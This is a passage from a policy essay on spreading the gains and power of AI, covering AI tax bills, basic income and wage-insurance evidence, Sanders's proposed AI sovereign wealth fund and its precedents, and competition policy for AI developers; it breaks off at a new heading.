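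Companies can move profits on paper even more easily. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, which lets other countries collect the difference when a haven charges less. But most frontier AI companies are American, and in June 2025 the G7 agreed in principle to exempt American-owned multinationals from the tax's main international charges. The wider group of countries adopted an exemption in January 2026.

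Governments can reduce this problem by taxing AI where customers use it, since a hospital in Lyon will not move abroad to avoid the tax. Britain and France already tax the local revenue of large digital platforms in this way. But a smaller country that can collect such a tax from an AI company may still be unable to withstand pressure from the company's home government. Canada abandoned its digital tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

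Wealth taxes have faced the same pressure. The OECD counted 12 member countries that taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990 and only four in 2017. The reasons included the mobility of people and assets, exemptions, and low revenue. The United States is better placed than most countries to tax wealthy people who might move abroad, because it taxes its citizens wherever they live and taxes some wealthy people when they give up citizenship.

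### What AI companies and legislators have proposed

In April 2026 OpenAI warned that AI could reduce the tax revenue that pays for Social Security and Medicaid. CFO Dive reports that it suggested higher taxes on corporate income, the largest capital gains and "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes on automated labour. It also suggested credits for firms that keep and retrain workers. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory", so it could still oppose any particular bill.

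Fortune (2026) compares this with a plan from the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, who would exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. Khosla estimates that people with incomes above $10 million pay 40% of all capital gains taxes. His plan would help most households, but they would lose some of their leverage as taxpayers, and the government would depend on a small group of investors who could threaten to leave.

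In June 2026 Amodei proposed measures that would depend on how bad job losses became. Governments would first use wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and accept that some of these would be inefficient. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains.

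Two bills introduced since then would tax AI use directly. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 7 August. It would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is higher. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of token value and 3% of revenue, with increases if unemployment rises above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. A company that runs an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

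The automatic increase is good because Congress would not have to agree on a new tax during a crisis. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who stop looking for work or accept much worse jobs. The open-weight rule would require officials to work out why a company adopted a model. The starting rates are also low. If AI companies had $200 billion of taxable revenue, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, or around 0.1% of federal revenue.

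Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits". It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that neither senator had a co-sponsor. All three bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

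### What income support can do for political power

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part or all of the difference between an old salary and a lower new one. The United States has tried it on a small scale for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference for up to two years, with a cap. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s had much weaker results. Neither programme provides much evidence about a labour market with few jobs, because wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find work.

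A basic income avoids that gap but costs far more. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 10% of GDP. In the tax example with a 20% labour share, the capital tax would have to be 35% to restore the old revenue and fund a payment worth 10% of income.

A secure income might give recipients more power to bargain by helping them survive a long strike. In the bargaining illustration, that might raise p, the chance that people manage to act together. It can't raise L, the output they could withhold, because money doesn't make anyone's work harder to replace. A secure income might also give people the time and confidence to take part in politics.

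The largest American trial gives little support to either hope. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced employment by two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. The quality of recipients' jobs did not improve, although the money could in theory have let them hold out for better ones. In a companion study, David Broockman and colleagues found little effect on recipients' political attitudes or participation.

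In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared 195 villages that received cash with 100 that did not. Recipients did not work less overall, but many moved from paid employment to running their own businesses. This suggests that cash can make people less dependent on an employer when they have another way to earn a living.

The most interesting political result comes from Finland, which in 2017 and 2018 paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without conditions, whether or not they found work. Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen found in *Policy Feedback and Civic Engagement* that recipients' turnout in local elections rose by about three percentage points. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, so the most likely explanation is that recipients no longer had to satisfy officials to keep it. This was one experiment in a country with unusually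 trusted institutions, but it suggests that the terms of a payment can matter more than its size.

There is better evidence that guaranteed work strengthens workers' bargaining position than that cash does. India promises rural households a number of days of paid public work each year, and the government introduced a reform that made the scheme work better in randomly chosen areas. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Public) Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) reports that 86% of poor households' income gains from the reform came from outside the scheme, partly because private employers had to pay more. Casar's jobs programme could have a similar effect, but only while private employers still wanted to hire people.

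A government can also use payments to win support. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito found that families just poor enough to qualify for a Uruguayan cash programme were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government than families just above the cutoff. Gratitude is a reasonable response to a useful policy, and the study found no threats. But a ruler who could stop the payments at will would have a powerful way to punish opponents, especially if they had no wages to fall back on.

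A legal entitlement partly protects the people who receive it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. But the ruling doesn't stop the legislature from changing the law. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years, then lost his pension when the government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Court upheld the loss of his pension, holding that contributors have no property right to future benefits.

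Large groups of people who receive a government benefit can defend it by voting. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security turned older Americans into unusually active voters, because they had a benefit to protect. A universal basic income might do the same for everyone, as long as elections remain free.

Assets give people somewhat more independence than government payments do. A family with $100,000 in shares can live for a while after a government stops its payments, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments of their own, as an alternative to basic income. But poor families might have to sell their investments in an emergency, and without limits on sales, the shares could end up with the people who already own most of them.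 A government that controls the courts can also confiscate assets, though it would have to take them from every household rather than just stop paying.

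## Public ownership of AI companies and dividends for citizens

A share in a company gives its owner a claim on part of the profits and, usually, a vote on who runs it. Governments can spread one of these without the other. For example, a public fund could pay each citizen $1,000 a year without giving them any say in what AI companies build. A government could also have the power to veto a company's decisions without receiving any profits to distribute.

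### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders supports both public ownership of AI companies and dividends for citizens. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own part of the result. He introduced a bill to do this on 18 June 2026.

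The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2022. It would therefore cover chip makers such as Nvidia as well as AI developers. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. (AT&T had about two years to carry out its breakup in the 1980s.)

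Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and someone who owned 10% of it would then own 5%. The Treasury would hold half of every class of share, including those with extra votes that some founders use to keep control. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation would go from owning 26% of the company to owning 13%.

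Seven commissioners would run the fund that held these shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House drew up. No more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would cast all of the fund's votes and put as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

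The fund could pay out 5% of its average value each year. But the bill only authorises these payments, so Congress would have to approve the money every year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of sending people cheques.

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it as in committee in August.

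### What the payments would be worth

Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would start with about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. A family of four would get over $4,100, a large sum for a poor family.

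The dividend would be small compared with what workers could lose. If the labour share of income fell by ten percentage points in a $31.8 trillion economy, workers would lose about $3.2 trillion a year, or $9,400 per American. The dividend would replace 11% of that loss.

The fund would grow if the AI companies captured the lost wages. If all $3.2 trillion became profit at companies the fund half owned, its share would be about $4,700 per American each year before tax. But much of the money might go to ordinary firms that use AI to cut staff, in which the fund would own no shares. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created, which suggests that AI companies might capture only a small part of the lost wages.

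The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Large American companies pay shareholders around 1.2% of their market value a year. At that rate the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person. The commissioners could use their votes to demand more, but the companies would have to pay private shareholders at the same rate, so a 5% payout would cost them $700 billion a year. That exceeds the nearly $600 billion of US AI investment projected for 2026 in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

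### Voluntary stakes

OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes a fund that would invest both in AI companies and in the many other firms that adopt AI, and might pay its returns directly to citizens. This design is better than Sanders's in one respect, because the fund would still gain if the profits from AI went to the firms that use AI. The proposal left governments and companies to work out who would pay for the fund.

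By July 2026 OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. OpenAI's stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, or $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

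President Trump likes the general idea. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) quotes him as wanting to make people "a partnership in this revolution". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that he has discussed voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders would force the companies to hand over stock. Officials also considered putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. As of July, the White House had published no details.

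The administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies in other industries, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Two of its deals separate financial returns from control over company decisions. The administration acquired 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Intel's shares rose nearly 400% in the following year. In US Steel, the administration has a "golden share", which earns no dividends but lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

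In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has argued for a national wealth fund that would help give citizens capital of their own, notably in his book *The Inequality of Wealth* (2024). The British government launched an AI fund in 2026 with £500 million, about £7 per resident, to back domestic start-ups and make the country less dependent on foreign AI. That fund is not meant to pay dividends to citizens.

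| Arrangement | Who gets the income | Who gets the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's bill | A public fund, which pays it out if Congress approves | Seven commissioners |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Citizens, possibly through direct payments | Undecided |
| US government's stake in Intel | The Treasury | The government, which mostly has to follow Intel's board |
| US government's golden share in US Steel | The company's private owner | The private owner, subject to government vetoes |

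### What happened in Alaska, Norway and Sweden

Alaska has paid a citizen dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the payments discouraged work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They combined other states into a "synthetic Alaska" that matched the real one before 1982, and compared the two afterwards. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but that recipients' local spending created jobs for others.

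Later work by Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer used year-to-year changes in the size of the dividend. They found both effects, and estimated that an extra $1,000 per person reduced labour market activity by 0.8% over a year. The reduction is small, but the studies concern payments of about $1,000 to $2,000 in a state with plenty of paid work, so they can't show what people would do with a dividend large enough to live on.

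The Alaskan fund has lasted better than the dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not its earnings. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it should use part of the earnings to help balance its budget after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation, and 83% said no. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker in 2016 vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that dividends, like other spending, needed the legislature's approval every year. A 2018 law let the state draw regularly on the fund to pay for government.

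Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025, the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A sustainable payout of five per cent would be around $6,000 for each Alaskan, so most of the payout now goes to the state government. The payments Sanders proposes would also need annual approval, so they too could be diverted to government spending.

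Norway's sovereign wealth fund, now worth more than $2 trillion, helps pay for public services instead of paying dividends to citizens, so it can't show how dividends affect work. Norwegian governments follow a guideline that limits spending from the fund to its expected real return, which they have estimated at 3% a year since 2017. Parliament could abandon this guideline with a simple majority, but the main parties have kept to it for 25 years. The guideline has not shielded the budget from booms, though. *Commodity Prices and Fiscal Policy Design* (2019), by Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud, used a statistical model that let the government's behaviour change over time, and found that public spending followed commodity prices more closely after the guideline began.

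Norway's fund is also a poor precedent for Sanders's plan because it is much larger per citizen and its investments are more restricted. It has about $360,000 for each citizen, while Sanders's would have about $20,600. Norway's fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any company, and it invests only abroad.

The closest precedent for making companies issue shares to the public comes from Sweden. In 1976 its main trade union confederation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that would have required larger companies to give new shares worth 20% of their yearly profits to funds controlled by workers' organisations. Business owners fought the plan for years, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that used taxes to buy shares. The centre-right government elected in 1991 abolished the funds.

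One election was enough to end Sweden's funds, which weakens an argument for public ownership made in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper suggests that ownership would outlast changes in political mood better than a tax, because a narrow majority can cut a tax rate but would find it harder to give up shares. Alaska's fund may have been safer than Sweden's because it paid residents every year, while the Swedish funds paid individuals nothing.

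The Swedish case is also a reason for caution about polls. In a July 2026 poll, 69% of respondents backed Sanders's transfer of stock, but they had not yet faced an industry campaign against it. Answers also depend on the options offered. Dynan and colleagues report a 2025 survey of 12,000 Americans on how people should get an income if robots and AI did almost all paid work. A guaranteed public job was the most popular answer, with 39%, followed by a universal cash payment with 31%, but ownership was not an option.

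### An owner that also regulates

A government that profits from AI companies may be reluctant to restrain them. When OpenAI discussed its 5% gift, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models, and Washington had delayed one of them days earlier. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot be neutral if it owns part of companies that it also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

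Some evidence supports this worry. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how public and private bodies in the United States complied with clean air and drinking water laws. The public bodies broke the rules more often and were less likely to pay a penalty. Most of them belonged to local governments and served the public directly, so the comparison with a federal stake in OpenAI is loose. In a closer case, Norway's parliament in November 2025 suspended the ethical rules that make its fund sell certain shares, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

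Defenders can reply that governments already have a financial interest in every profitable company. Dynan and colleagues describe taxes on profits as an implicit ownership stake. The federal government takes $21 of each $100 of corporate profit in tax, and few people conclude that it can't regulate business. But Sanders's bill would also give the fund half of the remaining $79 at AI companies, raising the public's claim on their profits to $60.50, nearly three times its claim on other companies' profits.

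The design of a fund can reduce the conflict. If every developer gives the same percentage, officials have less reason to favour one over another. If the fund invests broadly, as OpenAI suggests, less of its income comes from AI companies. Sanders relies instead on the duties of directors, who could legally put public safety ahead of profit. This would help within the companies, but it would not bind a Congress that had come to depend on the dividends.

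### Seven people with half the votes

Sanders's bill would move power from a few company leaders to a few public officials. The Washington Examiner raises this serious objection in its headline, *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. Formally, half of the votes would only let the commissioners block decisions. In practice, the other half would be split among many shareholders, so the commissioners would win whenever even a few shareholders voted with them.

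Under the bill's safeguards, commissioners could not own AI shares, could not have worked for an AI company in the two years before taking office, and could not join one for five years after leaving. They would publish their votes every quarter. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. The leaders of the majority party in each chamber would supply both lists of candidates, so a party that held the White House and Congress would choose all seven commissioners, although three would have to come from outside the party. Their five-year terms would not be staggered, so one president could fill every seat at once. And in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove officials with similar job protection from several agencies while their lawsuits continued.

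The same seven people would also vote half the shares of competing companies, a problem raised in American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*. The bill bans the commissioners from coordinating rivals, but an owner of half of every AI company gains little when one of them takes customers from another. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that air fares were 3% to 7% higher on routes where the same investors owned competing airlines, though other economists who reanalysed the data dispute the result.

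The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government's investments in AI companies often come with the right to take part in decisions. Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who use those rights, so public ownership there does nothing to spread power. In a democracy, whether public ownership spreads power depends on how many people or bodies independently control the votes. Congress could divide the shares among several funds with different boards, stagger the commissioners' terms, or cap the fund's votes at 10%, as Norway does, while letting it collect the income from its remaining shares. A cap would give up much of the control that Sanders wants, but a would-be autocrat who captured the fund would also gain much less control.

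### Falling prices and lost investment

AI share prices move quickly. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and closed its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. According to Fortune, the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December. Half of the company would have been worth about $750 billion at the offer price and $1.08 trillion on 4 December. The difference is roughly $1,000 per American, or about one year's payment from Sanders's fund.

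Short swings like this would hardly affect the payments, because the bill bases them on the average of the fund's month-end values over a year. If one month-end value out of twelve were 45% higher, the average would rise by less than 4%. A long slump would reduce the payments much more. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. A fall that deep would cut a $1,030 payment to about $230.

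Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose them.

Owning AI shares could insure workers against losing their jobs to AI. The shares should be worth most if AI replaces a lot of human work, which is when people would most need another income. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will fall, but more people will still have their jobs. This insurance would fail if a crash in AI shares caused a recession, and the Congressional Research Service reports warnings that it could.

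Although the tax is called "one-time", it would affect later investment, because whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is then worth $110 billion. The fund's half is worth $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion, and the original private owners have $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The original owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion.

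Companies could avoid this by borrowing, since the tax applies only to shares, but heavy debt would make them more likely to fail in a slump. The bill would also discourage people from founding AI companies, because half of any firm that passed $200 million in annual sales would go to the fund. Raising the threshold and exempting shares sold for cash would remove much of the problem. Sanders may not see slower investment only as a drawback, since he also says Americans need to be able to slow AI down.

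The companies or their shareholders might also challenge the transfer's constitutionality in court, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the transfer survived, companies would find it hard to avoid. Dynan and colleagues point out that companies shift profits and use special deductions to leave more for their shareholders, and the public would be one of those shareholders.

### People in other countries

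Sanders argues that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, but his dividends would go only to Americans. If the fund divided $350 billion a year among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43. The bill would also take wealth from some foreigners. Norway's fund owns shares in most large American technology companies, and the new shares issued to the Treasury would halve its stake in every AI business the bill covered.

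American legislators answer to American voters, so a fund that paid the whole world would be much harder to defend at home. Other countries can tax the AI services their own people use. They can also buy AI shares, as Norway has, but this mainly helps countries that are already rich. The countries with the least money to invest may also have the most to lose if AI replaces the work they now do for foreign customers, and no national fund addresses that problem.

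### Accounts in citizens' own names

A government could give shares directly to citizens instead of putting them into a public fund. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control of capital they give people. A basic income gives them the least, since they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public fund adds the rights of a shareholder, which still apply if a company moves abroad. Individual accounts give them more control because citizens hold the shares themselves. Divided equally, Sanders's $7 trillion would give each American about $20,600 in stock.

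The United States has made a small start by giving children born between 2025 and 2028 a Trump Account with $1,000 from the government. Anthropic (2026) proposes making such accounts permanent, extending them first to young adults and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and adding shares in AI companies. It accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for permanent near-term job losses. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 would grow to only $2,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday. The journalist Rana Foroohar, in WNYC's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*, calls such measures admirable but doubts that they will close the wealth gap. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*.

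Accounts seem harder to take back than payments. Britain gave every child born from September 2002 a Child Trust Fund, usually with £250 in it. A new government stopped opening them for babies born after the start of 2011, but children who already had one kept it.

Ownership may not stay widely spread if citizens can sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply during a severe economic crisis, and a small group of investors and managers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but citizens could then spend only the dividends and couldn't sell their shares to raise money in an emergency.

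Accounts also spread income better than they spread voting power. The law requires Trump Accounts to hold index funds, which buy shares in hundreds of companies, and the funds' managers normally vote those shares. If millions of Americans held AI shares this way, a few asset managers would gain influence over AI companies. Congress could make the managers follow each account holder's instructions, but small shareholders vote only about a third of the shares they own directly. A public fund with an accountable board might represent them better, as Trammell and Ho recognise, because it can study the issues and vote everyone's shares together.

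Trammell and Ho's most extreme option would give each citizen ownership of particular machines and physical control over them, through a switch that could shut them down. Unlike a dividend or an ordinary share, this would raise L, the output that people can withhold in the bargaining illustration. They offer the option mainly to illustrate the principle, and they warn that its risks are immense. A hacker who gained control of enough switches could halt hospitals and power stations, and a government could order people to hand over their switches.

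## Competition policy, public computing and open models

Taxes and public shares redistribute what AI companies earn, but they leave the industry with as few suppliers as before. Competition policy, public computing and open models are meant to give customers and governments an alternative, so that no company can dictate terms to them. How much they can achieve depends on why the industry has so few suppliers.

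### What pushes AI towards few suppliers

To compete at the frontier, a company has to pay for training before it has anything to sell. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, and later models have cost several times as much. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips and depends on the Dutch company ASML for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes ASML's position as a near-total monopoly.

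Popular products bring in data about what users want, which can improve the next version. A developer with the best AI can also use it to do research on its successor. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that advantages in data and compute reinforce themselves in this way.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. If training a model costs F and serving each customer costs c, the average cost of serving q customers is

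F/q + c

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $50 a year to serve. A firm with 10 million customers has an average cost of $150 per customer. With 100 million customers the average falls to $60, and with a billion it falls to $51. Large firms therefore have a cost advantage over small ones.

Even so, the market may not end up with one firm. If two firms split the billion customers equally, each has an average cost of $52. The market is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because the second firm has to pay for training again, but this adds only $1 per customer. Many customers would gladly pay that to have a choice. If training cost $100 billion instead, the average would be $150 with one firm and $250 with two, and a second firm would struggle to survive. The outcome therefore depends on how large training costs are compared with the whole market, and on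 whether c stays constant. If the first firm runs short of chips and its serving costs rise, a second firm may be able to supply the remaining customers more cheaply.

### The dispute over natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration at several layers of the industry and want governments to act before it gets worse.

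Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They compare a training cost of roughly $1 billion for a model like GPT-5 with about $5 billion to run OpenAI's services and over $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one firm could serve OpenAI's customers for $6 billion and two firms could do it for $7 billion. One firm is still cheaper, which fits the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but a 17% higher cost is small enough for competition to survive, especially if customers prefer different products.

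Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of the research that made the training run possible. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. They also doubt that user data will protect the leaders, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

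John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) gives a reason to doubt that a bigger market will support more firms. Sutton studied food and drink industries in six countries. Where companies competed through advertising, they spent more on it as their markets grew, so even very large markets stayed concentrated. Spending on AI training may follow the same pattern. If a better model wins customers, each developer has a reason to spend more on training whenever the market expands, and followers could afford to match only the previous year's models.

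The current state of the industry supports parts of both arguments. The three leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have repeatedly overtaken one another. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on a general capability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model that scored at least 155, and the differences between the four models were within the margin of error. Prices have also fallen. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, an essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that regulators' investigations have yet to demonstrate lasting market power or harm.

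Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this gap, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from the UK government's AI institute. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

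| Estimate | What it measured | How far open models lagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK institute, August 2026, in Semafor | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
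| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Even a lag of ten months leaves little time to charge monopoly prices. There is also no sign yet of a leader extending its lead by using AI to improve AI, although the estimates cover only released models and would miss a system kept for a developer's own research.

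Fast-following depends on someone continuing to release model weights, a weakness that Goldstein and Salib pass over. They name Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as suppliers of open models. But Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through interfaces that the companies control. Most of the strong open-weight models now come from a handful of Chinese firms, which could also choose to withhold their weights.

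On balance, the market for models looks more like an oligopoly with fast followers than a natural monopoly. Even Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among developers in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a year after their warning. This competition is more reassuring about prices than about power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a 2045 economy in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit. They call such companies "immensely powerful", even though none of the four could overcharge anyone. Their argument also leaves out chips and cloud computing, markets they accept are substantially more concentrated.

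### Merger control and separation

Competition authorities can stop a company from buying a rival or an essential supplier. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of its competitors license. The US Federal Trade Commission sued, British and European regulators objected, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022. Arm remained independent, and Nvidia's rivals continued to use Arm's designs.

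Cloud companies have mostly avoided merger review by investing in AI developers without buying them. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that its merger powers did not cover Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, the authority treated the hiring as a merger but cleared it. Legislators could close part of this gap by making large investments and mass hirings reviewable even when nobody acquires control.

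Separation goes further by forcing a company to split businesses it already owns. For example, a government might require the owner of a cloud service to sell its AI developer, so that the cloud service has no reason to favour that developer's models. The best precedent is the 1984 breakup of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022) that American inventors later filed more telecommunications patents, and more varied ones.

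Courts have been reluctant to repeat this. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, but he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some data with rivals. Nearly five years passed between the lawsuit and the remedy, and ChatGPT was released during that time.

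Separation could also reduce competition. Google designs its own AI chips, which makes it one of the few serious challengers to Nvidia, and it could afford to develop them partly because it also runs a cloud and trains models. Splitting these businesses into three companies might leave Nvidia stronger. The case for separation is stronger when a company controls something essential to its rivals and has been caught denying it to them.

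Strict enforcement can also hinder safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from collaborating on safety research. Competition authorities could reduce that fear by publishing guidance on what rivals may share, such as test results for dangerous capabilities, while still prohibiting agreements on prices.

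### Rules on access and switching

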